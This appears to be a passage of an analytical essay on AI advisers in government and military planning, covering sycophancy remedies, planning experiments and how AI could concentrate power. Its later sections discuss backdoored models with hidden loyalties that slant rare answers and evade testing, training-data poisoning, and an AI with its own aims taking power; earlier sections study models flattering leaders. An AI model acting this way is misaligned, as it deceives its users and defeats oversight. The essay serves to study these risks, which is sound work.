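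Neutral wording addresses the cause of flattery, because a model cannot tailor its answer to an opinion it does not know. In the earlier example, this could raise the share of the leader's mistakes that the model catches from 15 to 75 per cent. But the model may still find his opinion in his speeches, in the attached briefing papers or earlier in the same conversation, and an aide who knows it may reveal it when drafting the question. It would help if the leader wrote down his own estimate first and someone who had not seen it then asked the question.

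Staff can also test a model for flattery by asking it the same question in separate sessions, posing in some as a leader who expects to win and in others as one who expects to lose. If the model gives a higher chance of victory when the leader expects to win, its agreement is weak evidence that the leader is right. Staff need to repeat each version many times, because models often give different answers to identical questions.

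Requiring a model to give counter-arguments takes little effort, and Elbaum and Panter's crisis game offers indirect evidence that it could help. Their model escalated much less when it first had to write out ways to calm the situation, and making a model list the strongest objections before it recommends anything might have a similar effect. Because the model would produce objections to good plans and bad ones alike, the leader would learn nothing from their presence and would have to judge their content. But a section that appears in every memo is easy to skim.

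The design of the software can encourage that work. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A legal duty of review cannot ensure this kind of attention, because a reviewer can sign off without checking the output.

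Consulting several models helps only if they fail in different ways. If three independent advisers, each right 75 per cent of the time, all agree with a leader who is 60 per cent sure, he can be 98 per cent sure. If all three are like the flatterers in the example, he should be at most 68 per cent sure, and only 63 per cent if they always make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so their mistakes probably overlap. Using one model to judge advice from others might also put a human dissenter's memo at a disadvantage. A 2025 study that Incrussia also describes found that language models systematically gave lower ratings to texts by humans. Consulting several models also gives an aide more answers to choose from when briefing the leader, unless the leader sees them all.

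A human challenger can contribute information that no model has, such as the fact that seventy repainted vehicles do not start. But in an autocracy he needs protection, and the software may provide some. An officer who would never tell a ruler that his plan is bad might pass on a list of objections that the software had produced under a standing order. That would spread the blame, though the ruler could still hold whoever chose the software responsible. In a democracy the challenger risks his career more than his life, and a model could help him prepare his case as quickly as the plan's supporters prepare theirs.

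Each of these remedies makes the adviser less pleasant to use. No published trial appears to have tested them on heads of government.

### Would a ruler keep a frank adviser?

Ordinary users tend to prefer a model that flatters them. In the 2025 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They preferred it even when its advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Cheng's team argues that developers therefore have little commercial reason to reduce flattery.

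A ruler who can switch advisers freely may select a flatterer without meaning to. Suppose he faces ten questions, is 60 per cent sure of his answer to each, and replaces any adviser the first time it disagrees with him. The independent adviser from the earlier example agrees with him 55 per cent of the time, so the chance that he keeps it through all ten questions is about 1 in 400 (0.55¹⁰). The flatterer agrees 91 per cent of the time, so its chance is 39 per cent. Few rulers are that impatient, but a milder preference for agreement would have the same effect more slowly. The ruler could believe he had kept the adviser with the best judgement, because it agreed with him most often.

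Switching advisers is also much easier when they are software. When Saddam dismissed his army chief of staff in 1990, he had to find another general, and every other officer learned that candour could get them dismissed. A ruler can change a model's instructions in a minute. This doesn't make other models less candid, which is a real advantage over frightened officers, but the engineers and aides who maintain the models still learn that candour is unwelcome.

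A ruler might keep a frank model for several reasons. He can hear its objections alone, whereas a minister who contradicts him in a meeting also challenges his authority in front of others. A model has no faction and cannot replace him. Some autocrats know they lack honest information, as Xi Jinping's distrust of his officials' statistics suggests. A ruler preparing for war also has more to lose from a wrong answer than a person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend.

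These reasons are strongest on subjects where events soon expose a mistake and the truth does not reflect badly on the ruler, such as oil prices or another country's election. They are weakest on the question of whether his own army is ready to fight, because a frank answer reflects badly on him or people he appointed, and no war has yet proved it right. An elected leader may dislike that answer just as much, but he has less power to stop a legislature or an opposition party from asking a different model the same question.

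## How AI drafts military and strategic plans

Once a leader has settled on an aim, a staff draws up plans to achieve it, and those plans largely determine what the leader can then order. Software can now draft parts of such plans in seconds. In most Western forces, this planning belongs to the operational level of command, between strategy and tactics. Hochfellner (2026) explains in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that this level turns strategic objectives into tactical actions that forces can carry out together.

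### From the mission to the orders

Most armies follow a similar sequence of steps in staff planning, though they name the steps differently. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the commander wants, what forces and time it has, what limits it must respect and what it doesn't know. Where it lacks a fact, it writes down an assumption so that work can continue. Language models are useful at this stage because the staff has so much to read. They can condense a long directive, list its tasks and point out contradictions. They can also list the assumptions, though they may miss one that everybody shares and nobody has written down.

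The staff then drafts courses of action, often about three. Software can combine units, routes and timings into hundreds of versions and discard those that break a rule, such as versions in which aircraft would run out of fuel. A language model can turn the remaining versions into readable text.

Officers then wargame each option, playing it move by move against an imagined enemy. A computer can repeat the game thousands of times with different chance outcomes, or a model can play the enemy. The results depend on how the game's designers expect the enemy to behave.

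The staff next scores the options against criteria such as safety and speed, and recommends one. Suppose option A scores 8 for safety and 4 for speed, while option B scores 5 and 8. If both criteria count equally, B wins with an average of 6.5 to A's 6. If safety counts double, A wins by 6.7 to 6. Software does this arithmetic instantly, but someone still has to choose the weights, and a minister who sees only the final scores may not realise that the weights decided the result.

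Once the commander has chosen a plan, the staff writes orders for each unit. Software can draft these orders, check that they agree on times and places, and revise them all when one changes. This is probably its safest use, because officers can check the orders against the plan.

*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a sample answer from a Chinese command-and-control model. According to the answer, which reads much like a textbook, a commander reaches a decision by analysing the other side, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. The answer is no evidence that the model could carry out these steps well, which is much harder than describing them.

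*你的專屬 AI 參謀* ("Your Own AI Staff Officer"), by 謝 at a Taiwanese defence institute, lists three practical problems with ordinary chatbots: they invent facts on specialised subjects, their safety filters block military questions, and online services could leak secret plans. It proposes an open model that runs offline and looks up documents before it answers. That deals with the leaks and should reduce invented facts, as long as the documents are sound.

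### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the American project closest to high-level planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, has run it at the Pacific and European commands, which plan for whole regions. Scale AI supplies the software. Its sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, claims that AI agents cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 per cent. The page gives no method or baseline and does not identify who measured the saving.

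The figure is still plausible, partly because it is modest. If drafting took 40 per cent of a staff's time and software cut that part by 90 per cent, total planning time would fall by 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9). The remaining time would go on meetings, approvals and waiting for other headquarters, which faster drafting does not shorten. These inputs are illustrative, since Scale AI has not explained its own calculation there. A time saving also does not show whether the plans improved.

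### The Nellis experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force's battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base held three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Developers built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during an operation.

The Air Force said AI tools let a staff make decisions seven times faster in the first experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

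The second experiment, in July 2025, covered only the choice of the best available weapon system for a given job. The official account, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". A general on the project was less enthusiastic in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of the AI's would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

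These accounts are hard to reconcile. Ten options are about three times as many as three, so the official figure of 30 may count everything the tools produced during the event. But the two statements about quality can both be true if the human plans were also often flawed.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer would need five hours to check those 300 at one minute each. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though the developers could have raised this above 90 per cent with a single adjustment. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 would be unusable, with no obvious sign of which ones.

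In the third experiment, held in September 2025, seven teams of developers worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on broader problems, such as moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports the Air Force's results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% (best tool) | 48% |

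The comparison is between the best of several tools and the typical performance of the human crews. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force also judged the plans, and neither account makes clear whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

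Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described other limits. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

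The result is still impressive. Cabinets and general staffs in a crisis also face unfamiliar problems with too much to read and too little time, and software that can keep track of all 20 pages would help them. One participant, a lieutenant, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That estimate seems more useful than the 97 per cent figure to anyone who has to finish the plan.

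In a harder test in May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools from different developers: one to sort incoming information, one to match forces to the situation and one to draft courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in that time. But when tools are linked, an error in one can carry into the next. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and each depends on the one before, the final answer is right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), unless somebody catches a mistake on the way.

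Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further experiment that gave the crew changing rules of engagement and real-world limits on supplies. This official account contains no figures for speed or quality. In it, Ohlund says the programme is moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", for which a score like 97 per cent would be much harder to justify.

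### What the Chinese army wants to buy

The best public evidence on Chinese planning software is *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, reviewed a large subset themselves, and checked the relevant ones against the Chinese originals.

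Some requests concern strategic decisions directly. The army wants systems that collect news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. One request was for software that would tabulate past events by time, place and circumstances and forecast where they would lead. At least one other was meant to help commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". The requests also include support for allocating resources and setting military objectives.

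Using open sources avoids the false reports of frightened officers, but large volumes of open-source material are easy to misread. A program that reads millions of articles could find far more false signs of war than the KGB's London station ever reported. Probasco and colleagues see a related problem for deterrence. If China relies on AI to interpret events, a foreign government can no longer be sure how Beijing will understand a warning or a concession.

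Most of the requests were small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, so their study doesn't show how common the strategic ones are. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the quotations.

### The "command brain"

Chinese military researchers have a more ambitious idea, an AI "command brain" that would help direct whole battles. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, says it is a long way off. The obstacles she lists are political risk, bias, unreliability, and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people. She also suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could use such a system to bypass disloyal ones. According to War on the Rocks, purges have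 left the army's top operational planning post vacant.

China's forces have little experience of war, so the army uses wargames to train people and to supply some of the missing data for software to learn from. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026), an article in the army's newspaper, describes a missile brigade that added an AI-controlled opponent to its simulator after soldiers complained that training felt like a video game. The software also scores each team's reactions, which officers used to judge partly by impression.

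This is probably good training, but it is less promising as material for a command brain, because a simulated enemy does what its designers think an enemy would do. Software that learned from a million such battles would be very good at beating the American or Taiwanese forces its designers imagined, but not necessarily the real ones.

Descriptions of the goal usually keep a person in charge. According to a think-tank report summarised by Euronews (2026), articles in the army's newspaper describe a future in which a commander sets the intent and AI systems act as "digital staff officers", assigning tasks and coordinating units.

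### The "digital chief of staff"

In April 2026 news sites around the world reported that a Chinese "digital chief of staff" had beaten human commanders by 43 per cent. The software supports a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, not the top command that its title suggests.

The figure comes from a paper by a team led by Bo Huang of China's National University of Defence Technology, published on 12 March 2026 in the journal Command Control and Simulation. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the researchers compared their system with five military experts who averaged 12 years' service and had research experience in amphibious warfare. The test simulated a beach landing followed by an advance inland with troops and armour. The system combined language models with battlefield reports to identify what the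 commander most needed to know. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* describes one case in which the system detected enemy units moving, identified that the reports did not account for the enemy's reserves, and recommended sending scouts.

That is valuable work for a staff assistant. The 43 per cent is harder to interpret, because news reports differ on what it measures. CW Pakistan says that the command team acted 43 per cent faster with the AI's help than before, whereas The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says that the AI decided 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. Even "43 per cent faster" is ambiguous. A ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes if the time fell by 43 per cent, but about 7 if the speed rose by 43 per cent.

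The other headline number, over 90 per cent, measures how accurately the system recalled or identified important information while jamming disrupted communications. Neither number measures whether the landing succeeded or the decisions were good. Five experts and one type of operation would also be a very small sample.

The researchers acknowledged that the system struggles with a new commander because it has no record of his past decisions. An assistant that relies on such a record may reproduce the commander's habits, including his blind spots. Such an assistant also suits an army that keeps its commanders in place, which the Chinese army has not been doing. The system was trained only on beach operations and had not been fully tested in cities or mountains, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*.

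Most of the coverage relays a single article in the South China Morning Post. In January 2024 the newspaper reported on an earlier paper in the same journal, linking Baidu's chatbot to a military laboratory, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that that paper was vague, involved no military AI and reported no experiment on Baidu's model. The dispute is a good reason not to repeat "43 per cent" without the paper's own definition, though it does not show that the 2026 report is wrong. It is also unclear whether units use the system, since CW Pakistan calls it deployed and The Defense Post describes China as testing it.

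### One false premise in every option

Suppose a country called Arden ships its grain down a river through its neighbour, Belmar. Belmar closes the river, and Arden's president asks his staff for plans to force it open. Their software drafts several hundred, and the staff shows him the best three.

| Option | What Arden does | Score in simulation | Why it should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closes the border to Belmar's exports | 78 | Belmar gives way within 30 days |
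| B | Occupies an empty island in the river | 74 | Belmar gives way within 30 days |
| C | Masses troops and sets a deadline | 71 | Belmar gives way within 30 days |

All three options rest on the assumption that Belmar will yield to pressure because it did six years ago, so the president has less of a choice than their differences in cost, risk and timetable suggest. Belmar's government had a large majority then. The present government depends on a nationalist party that will bring it down if it yields, so it will hold out whatever Arden does. The simulation cannot show this because its designers based Belmar's behaviour on the earlier dispute.

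Suppose each option has a 70 per cent chance of working if the premise is true and no chance if it is false. The president plans to try A, then B, then C. If he takes the premise for granted, he will put his chance of success at 97 per cent (1 − 0.3³). If the premise has only an even chance of being true, his actual chance is 49 per cent. Adding another hundred options of the same kind would bring it closer to 50 per cent but could not raise it above that.

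Human staffs also make the mistake of developing many versions of a plan that all depend on the same assumption. In the attempted hostage rescue in Iran in 1980, every refinement of the plan depended on having enough working helicopters. The mistake is harder to notice when software produces 300 options, because the search looks thorough.

Software could also help prevent this. The staff could ask a model what would have to be true for all three plans to work, or require at least one plan that would succeed if the main assumption were false. For Arden, such a plan might be a joint inspection of the grain ships, which Belmar's government could present at home as a victory. The president had excluded that idea before drafting began by asking for plans to "force" the river open. A model can start again from the opposite premise in a minute, which a tired staff with an hour left would rarely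 do. But it won't do so reliably unless someone asks, especially if the original premise is the president's.

### Aims, enemies and time

The judges at Nellis could rate plans by checking whether each one had enough fuel, but nobody can check that way whether an open river is worth ten years of hostility with Belmar. Software still needs some measure, and the easiest one here is the number of days until the river opens. A plan that opens it in 20 days and leaves Belmar looking for revenge would score higher on that measure than one that takes 40 days and settles the dispute. Payne's nuclear games had the same weakness, because players won by gaining territory.

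An enemy who adapts causes a different problem. Suppose Arden occupies the island and must supply it through a northern or southern channel. A convoy's chance of getting through depends on where Belmar's patrols are.

| | Belmar watches the north | Belmar watches the south |
|---|---|---|
| Arden goes north | 30% | 80% |
| Arden goes south | 60% | 20% |

Belmar has always watched the south, so a program that learned from past patrols recommends the north and forecasts an 80 per cent chance of success. Belmar soon notices, or predicts the choice with a similar program, and moves its patrols. The chance falls to 30 per cent. Arden's best response to an enemy who adapts is to choose at random, going north four times in nine, which gives it a chance of about 47 per cent wherever Belmar patrols. Software can calculate this easily if its designers treat Belmar as a player who responds to Arden's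 choices. Ohlund says that the Air Force's experiments now involve game theory. A real enemy can also do things that are not in the table, such as asking an ally for warships. Even the Chinese army's newspaper has warned that automated decisions may struggle when conditions change quickly, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

Faster drafting can help or harm a decision, depending on how leaders use the time it saves. Suppose Arden has ten days before its grain spoils. If drafting a plan takes eight days, ministers have two left to debate it. If software cuts the drafting to one day, they have nine, and could use them to ask what has changed in Belmar's parliament. But the president could instead strike on the second day to achieve surprise, leaving only a few hours for debate. He is more likely to do this if he fears that Belmar is planning just as fast, or if the promotion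 system rewards quick staffs.

Faster drafting may also make people less able to judge the drafts. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a former staff officer at the White House and the Pentagon, argues that agencies can automate much of this work and make better decisions as a result. But he warns that too much automation would erode critical thinking and make it unclear who is accountable, and that uneven automation would leave interdependent offices working at different speeds. Officers learn a plan's weak points partly by writing it. Hochfellner's remedy is to teach planning with AI in exercises that include compulsory pauses for reflection. This seems sensible, but staffs that pause in training can easily skip that step in a crisis.

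### From operational planning to strategy

Operational planning software searches for ways to reach an aim somebody else has set, within the forces and limits it is given. Strategic software would also have to choose the aim, compare every plan with doing nothing, and change the aim when the losses or expense became too great. For Arden, operational software would find the quickest way to open the river, while strategic software would assess whether the country could send its grain by rail, or would rather pay Belmar a toll than fight.

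Language models can already write advice of this kind, as Claude's memo on Iran showed. But to demonstrate automated strategy, a state would have to show that a system had set or revised a major aim, and that the system's choices compared well with those of capable people who had the same information.

No state has publicly shown an AI choosing the aims of a military or strategic plan. At Nellis, people supplied the commander's intent and software drafted parts of a plan to fulfil it. The Chinese battalion assistant worked on a landing that somebody had already ordered, and the UAE's Cabinet system works mainly on domestic policy. Thunderforge's advertisement uses the word "strategic", but a shorter planning time doesn't show who chose the aims.

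In laboratory work, China has come closest to giving an AI strategic command. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had built a "virtual commander" and given it supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the armed forces. They modelled it on a human commander, including his personality and flaws, and confined it to the laboratory. The wargame's designers still make the decision to go to war. The procurement requests for help with setting military objectives go further, but they don't show that such a system exists. A secret system could be well ahead of both.

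Planning and strategy are also less separate than military diagrams suggest. Arden's president might have negotiated if the army had told him that a workable plan would take two months. When software gives him three scored plans by the same afternoon, he may come to see force as the practical choice, even though nobody has asked the software whether to use force.

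## How AI advisers concentrate decisions in fewer hands

A president who can get three scored plans from software in an afternoon saves time and needs fewer officials to write them. When officials write the plans, he has to tell them what he wants, and they can question it, work slowly, talk to a newspaper, resign or refuse. Software can write the plans without them, so he no longer has to persuade those officials.

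### What officials do besides advise

Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, opposed the Iran hostage rescue mission and resigned over it. The mission went ahead, but his resignation showed Congress and the public that the cabinet had disagreed.

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order that evening, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months.

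Suppose that ten officials must cooperate before an unlawful order takes effect, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or leaking it. The chance that at least one will refuse or leak is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If AI cuts the number of officials to three, that chance falls to 27 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, and a leader can sometimes ask one official after another until somebody agrees, as Nixon did.

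Officials sometimes obstruct leaders against the public interest, stalling reforms that voters chose or leaking to protect a budget or a career. An elected leader could use an AI adviser to test a ministry's claim that something can't be done, which would be a gain for democracy. Losing officials' ability to obstruct does the most harm where they are the last check because no court or legislature can stop the leader, although officials in such countries are often already too afraid to speak up.

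Unlike an informal conversation, AI advice can also leave a written record of what the leader asked. For example, New Scientist obtained Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts through a legal request. In an autocracy, the ruler decides who reads the logs, and he may mainly want to see what his aides have been asking.

### Why insecure rulers choose weaker advisers

Rulers also worry that able advisers might betray them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Gehlbach, who co-wrote the model of applause for dictators, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a better-informed vizier, or chief minister, is better at telling which plots will succeed, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him. A mediocre vizier can't tell, so his safest course is to stay loyal. Weak and vulnerable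 rulers therefore give up competence to get loyalty.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that 30 per cent of plots are strong and the rest are weak, and that a plot succeeds only if it is strong and the adviser joins it. Staying loyal is worth 5 to the adviser, joining a successful plot is worth 10, and joining a failed one costs him 20. If *p* is the chance that the plot is strong, he gains by joining when

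10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 5,

which means when *p* is above 83 per cent.

| | Mediocre adviser | Able adviser |
|---|---|---|
| How often he judges a plot correctly | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that a plot is strong if he thinks so | 63% | 89% |
| What he does when he thinks a plot is strong | Stays loyal | Joins it |
| Ruler's chance of falling in each plot | 0% | 28.5% |

Suppose an able adviser's better policies are worth 10 to the ruler, and losing power would be a loss of 100. A secure ruler, with a 10 per cent chance of facing a plot, employs the able adviser because the expected loss from doing so is 2.85, less than the 10 he gains. An insecure ruler, with a 50 per cent chance, expects to lose 14.25, so he chooses a mediocre adviser instead. The ruler switches to the mediocre adviser when the chance of a plot rises above about 35 per cent.

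A ruler can't easily secure the able adviser's loyalty with higher pay, because no court can make an autocrat keep paying once the danger has passed. In the example, the adviser would stay loyal if his post were worth 7 instead of 5, but he would have to believe that the higher pay would last. Egorov and Sonin add that threats have a similar weakness, because a ruler has to survive a betrayal to punish the traitor.

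Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also asks why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent subordinates, but focuses on the subordinates' prospects without the dictator. A competent minister may expect the next ruler to need him too, so he has less reason to work hard to keep the current one in power.

These models rest on careful reasoning rather than measurement. One of the two economists who wrote the vizier paper called its model a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), comparing it to the simple model of the atom in school physics, and warned against using such models for precise forecasts. Saddam Hussein's trust in his son Qusay, who hid the truth about the repainted vehicles, fits the pattern, but one case can't show how common the pattern is.

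### An able adviser with nothing to gain from a coup

An AI adviser seems to offer a way out of the trade-off, because a model could judge as well as the able man without trying to seize power. In the example, the ruler would get the better policies, worth 10, without the risk. The secure ruler gains only 2.85, because he already employed an able adviser at a small risk. The insecure ruler gains the full 10, because he could not risk employing one. If this reasoning holds, the rulers who trust their officials least have the most to gain from AI advice. This would fit Lim's unproven suggestion that Xi Jinping may be betting on AI after his purges.

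More competent advice could benefit insecure rulers and other people too, because the rulers' blunders kill their own subjects and sometimes people in neighbouring countries. But Egorov and Sonin observe in their later work that disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward typically combine a huge miscalculation with institutions in which better-informed subordinates cannot stop the decision. An AI adviser might correct the miscalculation if the ruler listens, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop him if he ignores it.

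A ruler who relies on an AI adviser still risks betrayal. Somebody has to install the model, write its standing instructions and choose the documents it receives, and that person could tilt its advice without the ruler noticing. An able engineer would be better than a mediocre one at tilting the advice and at judging whether he would be caught. The ruler therefore faces the same choice between competence and loyalty with engineers that he faced with viziers, and if he hires loyal but mediocre engineers, he will probably get a worse model.

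Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a theory in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him. No one has shown that software used in government has this ambition, but a chief of staff who controls the software may have it.

### The argument about AI and seizures of power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes this reasoning much further. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. This dependence spreads power through society, because people can refuse to cooperate in large numbers. If AI systems could do most of that work, a small group could seize or keep power without much help. The paper identifies three factors that would make this more likely.

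One way AI systems could concentrate decisions is by being loyal to a single leader. A civil service contains people with different consciences and different ideas of the law, whereas thousands of copies of one model would follow the same instructions. If those instructions put the leader above the law, no copy would object unless its training led it to.

A hidden loyalty is harder to deal with. Someone could secretly tamper with a system so that it appears to serve the state but favours their interests instead. It might give excellent answers on nearly everything and slant only the few that mattered to them. Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If one answer in 1,000 is slanted, a test of 100 randomly chosen questions has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing (0.999¹⁰⁰). Checking past forecasts, which helps to expose inaccurate advisers, would therefore be much less useful for detecting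 a hidden loyalty.

The remaining danger is exclusive access. If only one leader or company can use the best system for strategy, everybody who might oppose them has to plan without it. This could happen legally, for instance if a government classifies a system as secret and limits it to the leader's office.

The argument's starting point has good historical support, since many coups and dictatorships have failed when soldiers would not obey. The rest is reasoning about AI systems much more capable than any that governments are known to use, and about people who would choose to misuse them. The argument also concerns AI that does the work of governments and armies, a much bigger step than giving advice. An AI adviser would supply only strategy, which a small group might also lack.

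Developers could restore one of the checks that human officials provide by training models to refuse unlawful orders, if governments accepted such limits in their contracts.

According to a comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotter would have made it very easy for the AI to take power instead. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but many past coup plotters were careless.

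### Plans still need people to carry them out

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) makes the best objection to the idea that a few people with software could rule a state. It argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

Lian's point about repression also applies to advice. The mechanics responsible for Saddam's repainted vehicles were shirking, so no plan that used those vehicles would have worked, whoever drafted it. Nicolae Ceauşescu fell when his army changed sides. A better forecast might have let him flee earlier, but it would not have made the soldiers obey.

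A ruler could also use AI to watch his enforcers. He would then have to choose a threshold for flagging an officer as disloyal, much as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe for finding opponents, and each false alarm would give loyal officers a reason to desert him.

AI advice is most likely to concentrate power over decisions that take few people to carry out, because fewer people are then in a position to refuse. Holding down a rebellious city takes thousands of people, many of whom may have relatives there. A new tariff needs only customs officers, who will apply whatever rate they are given. Some of the most dangerous strategic decisions also take few people, such as a missile strike, which needs a few crews who may never see the target.

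Lian disagrees with Davidson's group less than it seems. Lian's claim is based on how regimes work now, when people do nearly all the enforcing, while the group's 2025 argument is about a time when machines might do much of it. The main question is how soon armed machines could replace unwilling soldiers on a large scale, which neither argument can settle.

### Legislatures, courts and opponents can use AI too

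Legislatures can consult AI models, just as leaders can. Ofrit Liviatan, who teaches a course on AI in policy design at Harvard, expects language models to speed up lawmaking, expose weaknesses in existing laws and find gaps in compliance, according to Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*. These uses would help a legislature at least as much as a cabinet. A committee with three staff members could use a model to check a 900-page budget overnight, or ask it what evidence would contradict the government's case for war.

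*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI benefits autocracies more because they can use it without oversight or public accountability. Molly Roberts, who co-wrote the study of censored Chinese encyclopedias, is similarly cautious in her conversation with Truex, *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*. She recalls that people once expected social media to be good for democracy, but it helped both organisers and repressive governments, depending on who used it better. She expects much the same of AI.

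That comparison seems sound for public argument, but it fits strategic advice less well. A legislature can buy the same model as the president, but it can't give the model the same intelligence reports, and the president can act before the legislature has finished its analysis. Opponents of an autocrat have the more basic problem that better analysis doesn't protect them. A judge in Saddam's Iraq could already analyze the law, and using AI to write a brilliant opinion would not have made him any safer if it offended Saddam. Wider access to AI therefore helps most in countries where courts and legislatures already have power.

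AI-written text can overwhelm the institutions that AI is supposed to help. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues grant that AI may make new kinds of institution possible by making it easier to think and organise. But they warn that agencies could receive more AI-written submissions than they can read. The number of well-written letters would then be a poor guide to how many people cared enough to write one. A president with a good AI summariser would cope with this better than a committee without one.

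### The ruler's exposure to whoever builds the system

A leader who dismisses his advisers and relies on one AI system has fewer people to fear, but he becomes much more vulnerable to whoever controls that system. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Harvard panel that any AI system that makes recommendations to a government "will be hacked", and that Russian attacks already manipulate the data on which models train. Waight and colleagues' finding that Chinese state media content had entered a large training dataset is stronger evidence of this weakness. Neither example shows that anyone has yet changed a government's decision this way.

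Outsiders can also influence AI companies. On the same panel, Carmem Domingues, a former White House adviser on AI policy, warned of a hypothetical case in which developers accept advertising money from their country's foreign adversaries and nobody outside the company can see how it affects the AI's answers.

An AI supplier's government can cut off foreign users' access to its models. By June 2026 the Trump administration had temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models on national security grounds, according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*. A foreign cabinet that relied on one of these models would have had to find another adviser at short notice, possibly during a crisis.

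Developers also have influence even when they mean no harm. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government that buys a leading model also buys the rules its developer trained into the model, so some authority over values passes from elected officials to a company. If training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in some of Payne's simulated crises, as Payne suspects, a defence ministry that relied on such a model would adopt part of a company's view about when to use force. Many people would prefer that view to their defence minister's, but the company and its engineers are unelected.

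Schneier expects governments to build their own models for sensitive work, and cites a public Swiss project as the first example. This would keep secret documents away from private companies and remove the profit motive. It would also put the training under the leader's control, which is much less reassuring in a dictatorship than in Switzerland. A ruler could instead use several systems from rival suppliers, much as some dictators keep rival secret services, but he would then still depend on human advisers he trusted to compare the answers.

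### Many governments, few models

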